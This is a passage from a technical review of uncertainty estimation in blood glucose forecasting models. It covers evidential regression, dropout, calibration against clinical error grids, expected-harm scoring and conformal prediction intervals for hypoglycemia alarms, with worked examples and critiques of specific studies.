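For example, let γ = 110, ν = 4, α = 3 and β = 360. The aleatoric variance is 180 and the epistemic variance is 45, so σ² = 225 and σ = 15.

Training adjusts the network so that the actual readings become more probable under their t-distributions. The loss for a reading y is

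L = ½ ln(πΩ) + ln Γ(α) − ln Γ(α + ½) + (α + ½) ln(1 + (y − γ)²/Ω), where Ω = 2β(1 + ν)/ν

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. Like the negative log likelihood for normal distributions, the loss is lowest on average when the width matches the errors.

Amini and colleagues added a penalty for confidence in wrong predictions:

penalty = |y − γ| × (2ν + α)

Tan and McBeth objected that this penalty does not include β, although β controls the scale of the uncertainty. They used a different one:

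penalty = |y − γ| × D, where D = α ln(β₀/β) + ln Γ(α) + 0.577(α − 1) + (β − β₀)/β₀

D measures the distance from a deliberately vague distribution with α = 1 and β = β₀, where β₀ is of the same order as the highest glucose value in the data. As α falls toward 1, σ grows without limit, so the penalty pushes the network toward a large σ wherever it makes large errors. Tan and McBeth gave the penalty a weight of 0.01 relative to the main loss.

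### Can the network tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart?

The main loss depends on ν and β only through Ω. In the example, Ω is 900 and σ is 15. Both would stay the same if ν were 1 and β were 225, with α still 3. The loss would also be the same for every possible reading, but the epistemic share of the variance would rise from 20% to 50%. The readings therefore determine the total uncertainty but not how it divides into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

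Something else must determine the division, such as the penalty or the course of training. Tan and McBeth's penalty includes β but not ν, so their choice of β₀ probably affects the division. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (2022) attributes the method's apparent success to patterns in how the uncertainties converge during training.

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) compares the epistemic uncertainty estimated by evidential deep learning with a reference distribution and finds that they generally disagree. It concludes that the estimates have no quantitative meaning, though their order may still be useful for tasks such as spotting unfamiliar inputs. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies evidential deep learning to clicks on search results, accepts this criticism but treats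 its outputs as a useful heuristic.

This criticism does little to weaken Tan and McBeth's results, because they tested the total σ. It would matter more for an app that used the epistemic part to warn people that their glucose pattern was unfamiliar to the model.

### Calibration and error tracking

The table gives ρ and the mean calibration error, in percentage points, for the Transformer and the baseline with heart rate as the fourth input.

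| Model | ρ, 30 minutes | Calibration error, 30 minutes | ρ, 60 minutes | Calibration error, 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, evidential | 0.68 | 3 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Transformer, dropout | 0.23 | 9 | 0.29 | 19 |
| Bayesian ridge regression | 0.48 | 12 | 0.52 | 10 |

The type of network affected ρ less than the method of estimating uncertainty did. With the other three sets of inputs, ρ ranged from 0.63 to 0.68 for the evidential LSTM and GRU networks and from 0.12 to 0.20 for their dropout versions. Evidential outputs did not reduce accuracy. With basal insulin as the fourth input, the evidential Transformer's 30-minute forecasts had an average error of 4.20% of the reading, compared with 4.36% for the plain version and 4.53% for the dropout version.

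Dropout was overconfident: its intervals contained too few readings. Tan and McBeth describe calibration error as independent of the forecast horizon, but for the dropout Transformer it roughly doubled between 30 and 60 minutes. A simple model gives a sense of the scale. If errors are normal, the nominal levels are evenly spaced and every σ is a fraction k of its correct size, then

mean calibration error = |½ − (2/π) arctan k|

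By this formula, the dropout σ was about 75% of the correct size at 30 minutes and 53% at 60.

Ridge regression was underconfident, which is typical when a model uses nearly the same σ for easy and hard cases. In the earlier example of quiet nights and meals, with standard deviations of 8 and 20 mg/dL, a single σ that matches the overall variance is about 15 mg/dL. About 48% of readings then fall within half a σ of the forecast and 75% within one σ, compared with 38% and 68% for a normal distribution.

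### The missing noise term

One would expect narrow intervals from Tan and McBeth's version of dropout. They trained those networks to minimize squared error and took σ only from the spread of the passes. That spread doesn't account for surprises such as the unplanned lunch in the earlier example.

Dropout can also include a noise term. *Improving Long-Term Glucose Prediction Accuracy with Uncertainty-Estimated ProbSparse-Transformer* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas in which each pass has its own normal distribution with variance 1/τ, where τ is a precision parameter. The total variance is the variance across passes plus 1/τ. In the five-pass example, noise with a standard deviation of 14.5 would raise σ from 3.8 to 15, and the 95% interval would contain the reading of 92.

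Adding a constant noise term could correct the coverage, but it would not change the ranking of forecasts by σ, or the dropout Transformer's ρ, at a given forecast step. The missing term therefore explains the overconfidence better than it explains the weak relationship between σ and error.

Better error tracking requires a noise estimate that changes with the situation, such as one that rises after a meal. A network can learn this estimate through one extra output for the variance. Martinsson, Schliep and colleagues (2020) used this approach for glucose forecasting in *Blood Glucose Prediction with Variance Estimation Using Recurrent Neural Networks*. It can also be combined with dropout, as in the Alzheimer's model described earlier. Tan and McBeth did not include a network with a variance output. Their evidential models may have done better simply because they learned how noise varies,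 in which case two outputs might have worked as well as four.

### How much of the correlation comes from lead time

Forecasts 30 minutes ahead are less accurate than forecasts five minutes ahead, so a reasonable σ is larger at 30 minutes. If researchers calculate ρ over all forecast steps together, this difference alone produces a positive correlation. Tan and McBeth do not state whether they calculated ρ this way.

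The effect can be large. Suppose the correct σ rises by 3 mg/dL every five minutes, from 3 at five minutes to 18 at 30 minutes, and is the same for every person at every time of day. A user could not learn from this σ whether tonight's forecast is less reliable than last night's. Yet if the errors are normal, ρ over the six steps together is about 0.52. If σ keeps rising at the same rate up to an hour, ρ over the twelve steps is about 0.56.

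The values for ridge regression, 0.48 and 0.52, are close to these and rise by the same amount. With tens of thousands of training examples, uncertainty about the weights of a linear formula is very small, so σ at any one step should be nearly constant. The small remaining differences could still rank forecasts to some degree, because ρ doesn't depend on their size. But lead time seems most likely to be the main source of the correlation.

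If that is right, the baseline for the evidential Transformer's 0.68 is about 0.5, which requires no knowledge of the patient's situation. The dropout results then look even worse, because pooling would have helped them too.

One of Tan and McBeth's plots suggests that the evidential σ responds to changes in glucose. The plot follows one patient over time, and the uncertainty band is visibly wider where glucose changes direction. Lead time cannot explain this widening, because each point averages the forecasts made for that moment across all lead times. In the same plot for dropout, the actual readings often fall outside the band. This evidence comes from one patient, and Tan and McBeth note that not all their models showed the widening.

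The reported accuracy also suggests that errors may have been averaged over steps. The evidential Transformer's 30-minute forecasts had an average relative error of 4.1%. The best model in *MetaboNet-Bench* (Jeffries, Wolff and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that combines many public datasets, had an error of 10.8% at exactly 30 minutes. If error grew in proportion to lead time, averaging over six steps would reduce 10.8% to about 6.3%. Differences between the datasets would have to explain the rest of the gap.

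Calculating ρ separately for each forecast step would settle the question. In *GlucoBench*, Sergazinov and colleagues calculate calibration this way and then average the results across steps.

### Filled-in readings and familiar patients

Some of the low error may come from how the dataset's curators prepared it. *ACTIVE-GLU*, a study of physical activity and glucose that used the same dataset, reports that the sensors recorded every 15 minutes. Tan and McBeth used the curators' preprocessed version, which has a value every five minutes, so about two of every three glucose values are probably interpolated.

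Interpolation can leak future readings into a model's input. Suppose the sensor read 120 at 12:00 and 135 at 12:15, and the curators joined the two readings with a straight line, which gives 125 at 12:05. A model forecasting at 12:05 could extend the line from 120 through 125 and predict the 12:15 reading exactly. A real device would not have that interpolated value at 12:05, because it depends on a reading not yet taken. If the curators used straight-line interpolation throughout, one in six steps of the 30-minute forecasts and one in twelve of the hour-long forecasts would be perfectly predictable in principle. Very small errors paired with very small σ values would also raise ρ. All the models had access to the same data, so this affects the absolute results more than the ranking of the methods, though a flexible network might exploit it better than others.

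A separate limitation is that the test measures how well the models forecast later days for patients whose earlier days they were trained on. This is realistic if a device can retrain on its owner's data, but it doesn't establish how well the models would forecast for a new user. Jeffries and colleagues tested models on known and new patients. The models were slightly more accurate for known patients, but so was simply repeating the last reading, so those patients' glucose may just have been easier to predict. The models ranked in the same order in both groups.

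This is reassuring about point predictions but provides little evidence about σ. Epistemic uncertainty should be larger for unfamiliar patients, so it is likely to have little effect in a test on familiar ones.

### Other glucose forecasts that include uncertainty

Before this comparison, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized blood glucose prediction for Type 1 diabetes using evidential deep learning*, had combined evidential regression with a recurrent network that could adapt quickly to new patients with little data. They forecast glucose 30 and 60 minutes ahead and used Amini and colleagues' original penalty.

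According to Tan and McBeth, Zhu and colleagues based their intervals only on epistemic uncertainty, multiplied by an empirically chosen factor. In the example with σ = 15, the epistemic standard deviation is 6.7, so the usual factor of 1.96 would give an interval from 97 to 123 instead of 81 to 139. A larger factor could make up the difference on average, but Zhu and colleagues did not measure calibration or compare their method with another source of uncertainty.

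Tan and McBeth mistakenly describe that model as the only earlier published glucose forecaster with an uncertainty distribution. Martinsson and colleagues had already estimated a variance for each forecast. Sergazinov and colleagues had also tested uncertainty more extensively than Zhu and colleagues. On five datasets, they scored the calibration of hour-long forecasts from Gluformer, their own Transformer, which outputs a mixture of distributions, and from the Temporal Fusion Transformer, which predicts percentiles directly. Gluformer had the lower calibration error on three datasets and the Temporal Fusion Transformer on two. The largest gap was between 0.06 and 0.23, on a dataset with only seven usable patients. The benchmark's other uncertainty score, the log likelihood, does not separately measure whether larger uncertainty means larger error.

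Huang and colleagues used a Transformer that selects part of its calculation at random, which has an effect similar to dropout. They averaged five passes per forecast and checked how many readings fell inside the 95% intervals on OhioT1DM, a widely used dataset of 12 people:

| Model | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 45 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 89.0% | 85.5% | 80.5% | 76.0% |
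| Gluformer | 94.5% | 90.8% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| TimesNet, a general forecasting model | 93.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 88.1% |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 93.8% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 90.2% |

All four were overconfident, and more so at an hour than at 15 minutes. The new model's coverage held up best, which shows that random sampling can produce better intervals than Tan and McBeth's dropout models did. But Huang and colleagues did not test whether wider intervals went with larger errors. Their accuracy is also hard to reconcile with other work. They report a root mean squared error of 10.9 mg/dL at an hour, but cite 31.1 for Zhu and colleagues' model on the same dataset. Rodriguez-Almeida and colleagues' best result was 39.7. The gap may be this large because the groups prepared or split the data differently, in which case the coverage figures might not apply to a real device.

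Rodriguez-Almeida and colleagues trained the Temporal Fusion Transformer to predict the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of future glucose. The range between the outer two should contain 80% of readings. They evaluated the percentiles with a normalized quantile loss, which for percentile q adds up

- q × (reading − prediction) when the reading is above the prediction
- (1 − q) × (prediction − reading) when it is below

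and divides twice the total by the sum of the readings. Models with more accurate median forecasts generally had lower losses, which the researchers interpret as accuracy improving as epistemic uncertainty decreases. For the 50th percentile, however, the loss is simply the total absolute error divided by the sum of the readings, so it has to fall as accuracy improves. The losses for the outer percentiles do carry information about the intervals, but they mix it with accuracy. When the researchers added the time, date and identity of the patient to the inputs for a dataset of 29 people, the loss for the 10th percentile fell from 0.042 to 0.032. This does not reveal how many readings fell inside the 80% range, or whether the forecasts with the widest ranges had the largest errors.

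Jeffries and colleagues' newer benchmark would suit such tests well, since its public data cover 1,895 people and it reports results at every five-minute step. It includes Gluformer, but it assesses accuracy and clinical risk without using the model's uncertainty.

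## When wide uncertainty is not clinical danger: glucose risk zones

σ can track error without tracking danger, because the harm from a wrong glucose forecast depends on what the patient does in response. Tan and McBeth assigned each forecast to a clinical risk zone, and the σ of their evidential Transformer correlated much more weakly with the zones than with error. Much of this gap arises because almost all the forecasts fell in the same zone, which by itself weakens the correlation, but σ also has real faults as a warning of harm.

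### How experts drew the error grids

An error grid is a chart with true glucose on one axis and measured glucose on the other. Lines divide it into zones according to what could happen if a patient acted on the measured value. Clarke, Cox and colleagues (1987), in *Evaluating clinical accuracy of systems for self-monitoring of blood glucose*, introduced their grid because most studies of glucose meters measured accuracy in ways that might not be clinically useful. According to Diabetes on the Net, the grid assumes that patients should raise glucose below 3.9 mmol/L (70 mg/dL) and lower glucose above 10 mmol/L (180 mg/dL), and that a reading within 20% of the laboratory value is accurate enough. *Noninvasive Glucose Sensing In Vivo*, a review of sensors, describes the five zones:

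- Zone A: the measured value is within 20% of the true one. (Pairs in which both values are below 70 also count.)
- Zone B: the error exceeds 20% but does not lead to wrong treatment.
- Zone C: the error leads to unnecessary treatment.
- Zone D: the true value is too low or too high, but the measured value looks normal.
- Zone E: a low value appears high or a high value appears low, so the patient does the opposite of what is needed.

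Later grids came from surveys of clinicians. Parkes and colleagues surveyed 100 endocrinologists for a grid published in 2000. It has separate versions for type 1 and type 2 diabetes because, according to *The Progress of Glucose Monitoring*, people with type 2 tolerate larger errors. *The hypoglycaemia error grid* follows Parkes's method for children with congenital hyperinsulinism. To build it, specialists rated the risk of hypothetical discrepancies from none to severe, and the researchers averaged these ratings for each of 10,000 pairs of values.

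Tan and McBeth used the newest general grid, from *The Diabetes Technology Society Error Grid and Trend Accuracy Matrix* (Klonoff, Freckmann and colleagues, 2024). The society convened 89 experts, who started from an earlier grid based on the opinions of 206 clinicians and smoothed its borders into straight lines. Zones A to E stand for no, mild, moderate, high and extreme risk. The same zones apply to fingerstick meters and continuous monitors. In data from 18 meters, switching from the earlier grid moved only 2.6% of readings between zones A and B.

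All these grids were designed for measurements, where a researcher compares a meter reading with a reference value from the same moment. Forecasts of later glucose are usually compared with sensor readings, which have their own errors. The patient can also change the outcome in the meantime. Someone who sees a forecast of 65 and eats may reach 100, which would make a good forecast look bad.

Researchers have used the grids for forecasts anyway. In *Offline and online data assimilation for real-time blood glucose forecasting*, Levine, Hripcsak and colleagues (2017) scored forecasts for people with and without type 2 diabetes on a measure derived from the Parkes grid. Jeffries and colleagues, including Klonoff, used the 2024 grid. The grids seem reasonable for comparing forecasting models with one another, but less so for comparing those models with monitors. Across 31 monitor studies, Klonoff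 and colleagues found that each extra percentage point in zone A went with an average relative error about 0.33 points lower. The corresponding figure between the evidential Transformer's one-hour and 30-minute forecasts is 0.52, so the same share in zone A can correspond to different average errors for a monitor and a forecast.

### Two forecasts on the Clarke grid

Suppose a model forecasts 280 mg/dL with σ = 25, and the reading is 310. The error is 30 mg/dL, or 10% of the reading, so the pair is in zone A. Glucose is high and the patient needs insulin either way.

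At another moment, the same model forecasts 85 mg/dL with σ = 10, and the reading is 62. The error is only 23 mg/dL, but that is 37% of the reading. The patient has hypoglycemia but the forecast looked normal, giving anyone who trusted it no reason to eat, so the pair is in zone D.

The first forecast had the larger σ and the larger error, as it should if σ tracks error well, but its outcome was harmless. A device that warned users only when σ exceeded 20 would have warned about the first forecast but not the second.

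How dangerous the second error looks depends on the grid. At a true value of 62, the Clarke grid goes directly from zone A to zone D, so a forecast of 74 counts as accurate and a forecast of 75 as dangerous. On the Parkes grid for type 1 diabetes, the pair lies almost exactly on the border between zones A and B. *Evaluation of commercial point-of-care glucometers for detection and monitoring of neonatal hypoglycemia* describes zone B errors as having little or no effect on the outcome, and notes that the 2024 grid has a very similar border between zones A and B. Tan and McBeth's zones may therefore treat some missed lows as harmless or nearly harmless.

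### What the correlation with risk zones can and cannot reach

Tan and McBeth numbered the zones from 1 to 5 and calculated ρz, Spearman's correlation between zone number and σ. Because so many forecasts are tied in the lowest zone, ρz cannot come close to 1.

To find the maximum, express ranks as fractions from 0 to 1 and suppose that no two forecasts have the same σ. The ranks of σ are then spread evenly and have a variance of 1/12. Forecasts in the same zone all share their average rank. In a zone that holds a share p of the forecasts, this removes the variance of an even spread of width p, which is p²/12. Weighting each zone by its share gives a total loss of Σp³/12, so the zone ranks have a variance of

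V = (1 − Σp³)/12

If σ sorts the zones perfectly, the covariance between the two sets of ranks is also V. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

maximum ρz = V / √(V × 1/12) = √(1 − Σp³)

At 30 minutes, 96.8% of the evidential Transformer's forecasts were in zone A. If the other 3.2% were in zone B, the maximum is √(1 − 0.968³ − 0.032³), or about 0.30. At an hour, with 89.2% in zone A, it is about 0.54. Tan and McBeth report only the share in zone A, but how the rest are divided has little effect on the maximum, because the cube of a small share is tiny. In Jeffries and colleagues' tests, nearly all the forecasts outside zone A were in zone B. Their best model had 87.65% of its 30-minute forecasts in zone A, 11.82% in zone B and 0.53% in zones C to E.

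The table applies the formula to the models that used heart rate as an input.

| Model | Horizon | In zone A | ρz | Maximum ρz | ρz as share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, evidential | 30 minutes | 96.8% | 0.208 | 0.30 | 68% |
| Transformer, dropout | 30 minutes | 96.8% | 0.098 | 0.30 | 32% |
| Bayesian ridge regression | 30 minutes | 95.5% | 0.203 | 0.36 | 57% |
| Transformer, evidential | 60 minutes | 89.2% | 0.337 | 0.54 | 63% |
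| Transformer, dropout | 60 minutes | 88.4% | 0.167 | 0.55 | 30% |
| Bayesian ridge regression | 60 minutes | 85.9% | 0.315 | 0.60 | 52% |

The evidential model reached about two thirds of the maximum ρz at both horizons, and the dropout model reached about a third. The higher ρz at the one-hour horizon therefore mostly reflects the larger number of forecasts outside zone A. The σ values were, if anything, slightly worse at separating the zones at that horizon.

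The last column gives ρz as a share f of its maximum. When almost all forecasts are in two zones, a random forecast from outside zone A has a larger σ than a random forecast from inside it with probability (1 + f)/2. For the evidential Transformer, this probability is about 84% at 30 minutes and 81% at an hour, and for dropout it is about 66% and 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Even 84% doesn't make a large σ a reliable sign of risk, because so many forecasts are harmless. Only 3.2% of the 30-minute forecasts are outside zone A. If a device flagged the 10% with the largest σ, at least 68% of the flagged forecasts would therefore be in zone A, even if σ sorted the zones perfectly.

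Lead time may also account for much of ρz, as it may for the correlation with error. Forecasts rarely leave zone A at five minutes ahead but do so more often at 30 minutes. Suppose the shares outside zone A at the six steps are 0, 0, 1, 3, 5 and 10%, which average about 3.2%. A σ that depended only on the step would then have a ρz of 0.19 over all steps, close to the evidential Transformer's 0.208. With a steadier rise, from 0 to 6.4%, ρz would be 0.12. If Tan and McBeth pooled the steps, that would explain why ridge regression, with its nearly constant σ at each step, did almost as well as the evidential model.

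Differences between patients could also contribute. Tan and McBeth show the grids of two patients, one of whom had forecasts spread over a much wider range of risk. If σ is larger overall for patients like this one, ρz will be positive even if σ is no larger for a patient's risky forecasts than for the same patient's safe ones.

The most serious limitation is that Spearman's correlation gives little weight to the difference between zone B and the dangerous zones, C to E. If Jeffries and colleagues' proportions applied to the evidential Transformer's 30-minute forecasts, about 9,680 of every 10,000 would be in zone A, 306 in zone B and 14 in zones C to E. The average rank would be about 4,840 in zone A, 9,834 in zone B and 9,994 in zones C to E, so moving from zone A to zone B would raise a forecast's rank by almost 5,000, but moving from zone B to a dangerous zone would raise it by only 160.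 Numbering the zones 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 would not change this, because the correlation uses only the ranks.

A model could therefore have a high ρz while giving its smallest σ to all 14 dangerous forecasts, which would lead a patient relying on σ to trust those forecasts most. If the model sorted zones A and B perfectly, giving the dangerous forecasts the smallest σ would lower ρz only from 0.30 to 0.28, still well above any 30-minute value that Tan and McBeth report.

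To detect this fault, researchers would have to report σ separately for each zone, for example as the share of dangerous forecasts whose σ is larger than that of the typical zone A forecast. They would also need more data, because forecasts made five minutes apart overlap almost completely. A single missed low can therefore produce several dangerous forecasts, and 14 such forecasts might come from only two or three episodes.

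Dangerous errors may also be concentrated where a model has the least training data. *Uncertainty-aware fourier-encoded attentive Bi-GRU for non-invasive blood glucose estimation* describes a model that estimates current glucose from light and skin-conductance sensors. On the Clarke grid, 96.3% of its estimates were in zone A, 2.8% in zone B and 0.9% in zone D. The zone D estimates were at the low and high extremes, where training data were scarce. Epistemic uncertainty should be large at these extremes, but a model trained on few lows may also fail to predict a coming one.

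### Why a large σ can be harmless

One reason is that the tolerated error grows with glucose. Zone A of the Clarke grid allows an error of 20%, which is 62 mg/dL at a reading of 310 but 20 mg/dL at 100. A forecast of 280 stays in zone A for any reading from about 233 to 350. If σ is 25 and the distribution is normal, the chance of leaving zone A is about 3%. For a forecast of 100 with the same σ, it is 41%. The forecast of 85 in the earlier example, with σ = 10, had a chance of about 10%, about three times that of the forecast of 280. Dividing σ by the forecast would correct for some of this, but not for the special importance of 70 mg/dL.

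Distance from a treatment threshold also matters. A forecast of 125 with σ = 20 leaves only a 0.6% chance of a reading below 70 or above 180. A forecast of 80 with σ = 10 has half the σ but leaves a 16% chance of a reading below 70. The first patient can ignore a large error in either direction, but even a small error in the second forecast may mean that the patient needs to eat.

The harm from an error can also depend on its direction. Torimoto and Okada (2026), in *Trends in accuracy management of continuous glucose monitoring systems*, explain that a falsely low reading may lead a patient to eat unnecessary carbohydrates, while a falsely high one may lead to too much insulin and so to hypoglycemia. Some errors do not change what the patient should do. If the forecast is 60 and the reading is 45, the error is a third of the reading, but the patient should eat in both cases. A single σ represents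 errors above and below the forecast as equally likely and does not indicate which would be worse.

### The probability of crossing a threshold

The simplest alternative to σ alone is the probability that glucose will cross a threshold. For the forecast of 85 with σ = 10, the probability of a reading below 70 is about 7%. For the forecast of 280 with σ = 25, it is practically zero. This correctly ranks the forecast of 85 as riskier, although many users would not act on a probability as low as 7%.

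Tan and McBeth tested these probabilities for hypoglycemia. One measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of warnings that are correct against the share of events found as the warning threshold changes. A perfect model scores 1. At the one-hour horizon, the evidential Transformer scored 0.85, ridge regression 0.74 and the dropout Transformer 0.73. Ridge regression scored only slightly higher than the dropout Transformer, although its ρz was almost twice as large. The probability of hypoglycemia depends on both σ and the point prediction. Ridge regression's σ sorted the risk zones better, but its point predictions were less accurate, with an average relative error of 10.1% against 8.8%.

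A threshold probability treats readings of 69 and 40 as the same event, though 40 is far more dangerous, and readings of 69 and 71 as different events, though they are almost equal. It also depends strongly on σ, as the earlier forecast of 110 showed, so an overconfident model understates the risk of low glucose even when its point predictions are good.

### Expected harm

Instead of counting every low reading equally, a device could weight each possible reading by the harm it would cause. Let d be the displayed forecast, y the later reading, p(y) the predictive distribution and r(d, y) a harm score for each pair. Then

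expected harm = ∫ r(d, y) p(y) dy

Error grids can supply r. *The surveillance error grid* (2014), the forerunner of the 2024 grid, gives each pair of glucose readings its own risk score instead of only a zone. Wakeman, Breton and colleagues, who describe software for the 2014 grid, report that its survey of 206 clinicians produced 337,561 risk ratings, one for each pair up to 580 mg/dL.

Even the coarser Clarke zones separate the two forecasts. The forecast of 280 has a 3.4% probability of falling in zone B and a negligible probability of falling in any worse zone. The forecast of 85 has a 2.8% probability of falling in zone B and a 6.7% probability of falling in zone D. With weights of 0 for zone A, 1 for zone B and 3 for zone D, expected harm is 0.034 for the first forecast and 0.229 for the second, nearly seven times as much. If the weight for zone D is 10, the ratio is about 21. With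 either set of weights, the forecast of 85 has the greater expected harm, even though its σ is smaller.

The size of the ratio shows how much the result depends on the weights. Clinicians rated the risk of wrong meter readings, not of wrong forecasts, and their average rating may not apply to a particular patient. For instance, hypoglycemia is more dangerous for someone who is asleep or driving.

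Minimizing expected harm can also mean displaying a forecast other than the model's best estimate. Suppose the device shows 78 instead of 85, but the predictive distribution is still centered on 85. A reading now lands in zone D only if it falls below 65, and the probability of that is 2.3%. The probability of zone B rises to 10.6%, because more readings are far above the displayed value. With zone D counted as 3, expected harm falls from 0.229 to 0.174. The patient would be safer by this measure, but would more often see a forecast that was too low and might eat unnecessarily. Showing the best estimate with a separate warning avoids this problem.

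Tan and McBeth lacked only the harm scores for this calculation. Correlating expected harm with the observed risk zones would have tested more directly than ρz whether the model's uncertainty could be used to warn of danger.

### Training with errors weighted by risk

Other researchers train models to account for clinical harm. Ordinary training minimizes average error, and most readings are in the normal range, so a model can score well while predicting low readings poorly. Jeffries and colleagues found that extending the recent trend in a straight line gave the most accurate forecasts in the lowest glucose range for horizons up to 30 minutes. Across all glucose ranges, this method was the least accurate at 30 minutes, with a root mean squared error of 30.6 mg/dL compared with 20.0 for the best model. It also put 2.59% of its forecasts in zones C to E, about five times the best model's share,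 so accuracy in the low range alone does not make a model safe.

*A clinically weighted loss function for risk-sensitive blood glucose forecasting* (Passant and Corradini, 2026) compares two loss functions for training a Transformer-type network to forecast glucose up to two hours ahead. One is ordinary squared error. The other weights each error based on the glucose range and on an error grid for continuous monitors, which also accounts for the rate of change.

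| Range of the actual reading | Clinically erroneous forecasts, ordinary → weighted | Mean absolute error (mg/dL), ordinary → weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13.2% → 8.1% | 26.6 → 16.4 |
| Normal | 2.7% → 2.4% | 23.1 → 25.1 |
| High | 4.1% → 4.1% | 30.0 → 34.8 |

Weighting removed more than a third of the clinically erroneous forecasts for low glucose. Errors became larger in the normal and high ranges, but the share of clinically erroneous forecasts there did not increase, which is consistent with the grid allowing larger errors at high glucose. The training weights came from the same grid used to evaluate the forecasts, so the improvement in its categories is partly what the training was designed to produce. The smaller absolute error for low glucose is evidence of improvement that depends less on the grid.

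Khamesian, Arefeen and colleagues (2025), in *Glycemic-Aware and Architecture-Agnostic Training Framework for Blood Glucose Forecasting*, used a simpler loss:

loss = w₁ × (mean error for lows) + (mean error for normal readings) + w₂ × (mean error for highs)

A search procedure that mimics natural selection set w₁ and w₂ separately for each patient, between 1 and 10, to minimize the overall root mean squared error on validation data. The weights therefore reflect what improved general accuracy, not how harmful clinicians consider a missed low. The loss also doesn't depend on the direction of an error. For a reading of 65, forecasts of 50 and 80 receive the same penalty, although only the forecast of 80 misses the hypoglycemia.

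Both methods change the point prediction, and neither result shows whether a model's uncertainty corresponds to harm. Combining them with a predictive distribution would create a new problem. Suppose a model learns probabilities by maximum likelihood, and the training gives low readings a weight of w. If the true probability of a low is p, the model will learn

wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With w = 5, a true probability of 7% becomes about 27%, so the model will give more warnings, but its probabilities will no longer be calibrated. The weighting also lowers point predictions. If the correct distribution is centered on 85 with σ = 10, the prediction that minimizes squared error with the same weight on readings below 70 is about 81. A general downward shift like this might explain why Passant and Corradini's errors shrank for lows and grew for highs.

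It therefore seems better to train the model to predict a distribution without harm weights, check its calibration, and apply the harm scores afterwards. A device could then assign a higher harm score to missed low glucose while its owner sleeps, without retraining the model or distorting its probabilities.

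## Glucose alarms built on prediction intervals

A device can act on uncertainty without harm scores by raising an alarm whenever a prediction interval extends below 70 mg/dL. Lops, Racanelli and colleagues (2026) built such an alarm for people with type 2 diabetes in *Risk-Aware Multi-Horizon Glucose Prediction for Type 2 Diabetes*. It caught 92.5% of hypoglycemic events, compared with 27.6% for an alarm based on point forecasts. But all their intervals at a given horizon have the same width, so a point forecast with a higher alarm threshold would have produced the same alarms. Maqsood, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Glucose Forecasting with Physiology-Constrained Neural Dynamics*, used intervals of varying width and withheld the most uncertain forecasts, but did not report how large the errors in those forecasts were.

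### Split conformal prediction

Both systems rely on conformal prediction. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, describe the simplest practical version, split conformal prediction:

1. Divide the data into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Train any forecasting model on the training set.
3. Use the model to forecast the n calibration cases, and sort the absolute errors by size.
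4. For a coverage of 1 − α, multiply n + 1 by 1 − α, round up to a whole number k, and call the kth smallest error q.
5. Give every new forecast the interval from forecast − q to forecast + q.

Suppose the calibration errors are the ten from the earlier example: 2, 4, 5, 7, 9, 12, 15, 20, 28 and 40 mg/dL. For 80% coverage, 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, which rounds up to k = 9, so q is the ninth error, 28 mg/dL. A forecast of 110 mg/dL then gets an interval from 82 to 138. For 90% coverage, q is 40. For 95% coverage, k would be 11, but there are only ten errors, so the interval would be infinite.

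If the new case is like the calibration cases, the method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α on average, whatever the shape of the errors and however poor the model. This is because the new case's error is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the combined order, so the chance that it is among the nine smallest is 9/11, or 82%. If no two errors are equal, average coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1).

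This argument assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. Glucose forecasts violate this assumption because windows that start a few minutes apart share most of their readings. A model may also be used on patients whose glucose is harder to predict than that of anyone in the calibration set. Researchers therefore still need to measure coverage on new patients.

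### The same width for every forecast

Lops and colleagues used a public dataset of 100 people in Shanghai. They used about 60% of the data for training, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing, with no person in more than one set. An LSTM network forecast glucose 30, 60 and 120 minutes ahead from two hours of data at 15-minute steps. The network had an added attention step, which gives more weight to the more informative past readings. The researchers calibrated each horizon separately, with a target of 90%.

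| Horizon | Coverage | Interval width (mg/dL) | Low alarm if forecast is below | High alarm if forecast is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.899 | 40.7 | 90 | 160 |
| 60 minutes | 0.905 | 62.1 | 101 | 149 |
| 120 minutes | 0.905 | 92.4 | 116 | 134 |

The last two columns follow from the widths, assuming the usual limits of 70 and 180 mg/dL. (Lops and colleagues refer to clinical thresholds without giving numbers.)

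Coverage is very close to the target, which is good for people the model had never seen. The calibration set contained 26,945 windows from only about 20 people, so a larger deviation would not have been surprising. A comparison with a single width for all horizons is less convincing. Lops and colleagues report that intervals 118.5 mg/dL wide covered 86.5% of the two-hour readings and intervals 92.4 mg/dL wide covered 90.5%. If both sets surrounded the same forecasts, the wider intervals could not have covered fewer readings, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

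These intervals can have good coverage, but their width can't show which forecasts at a given horizon are likely to have larger errors. All forecasts at that horizon have the same q, as in set A of the earlier example, so the rank correlation between width and error is undefined. The average two-hour error was 17.7 mg/dL in the recordings with the steadiest glucose and 33.6 mg/dL in the most variable ones. If errors are normally distributed, the fixed interval of ±46 mg/dL would cover about 96% of readings in the first group and 73% in the second.

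Pooling the horizons would hide this because of the lead-time effect described earlier. If the errors were normal, with spread proportional to the three widths, ρ across all forecasts would be about 0.34.

### An alarm equal to a higher threshold

The low-glucose alarm sounds if the lower end of any of the three intervals is below 70. For one horizon, the condition is

forecast − q < 70, which is the same as forecast < 70 + q

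At two hours, q is 46.2, so the alarm sounds when the forecast is below about 116 mg/dL. A program that compared the three point forecasts with 90, 101 and 116 mg/dL would sound the same alarms without using the intervals.

Lops and colleagues did not run this comparison. They tested the interval rule only against point forecasts with the unshifted threshold:

| Event | Rule | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
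|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low glucose | Point forecast | 0.276 | 0.790 | 0.002 |
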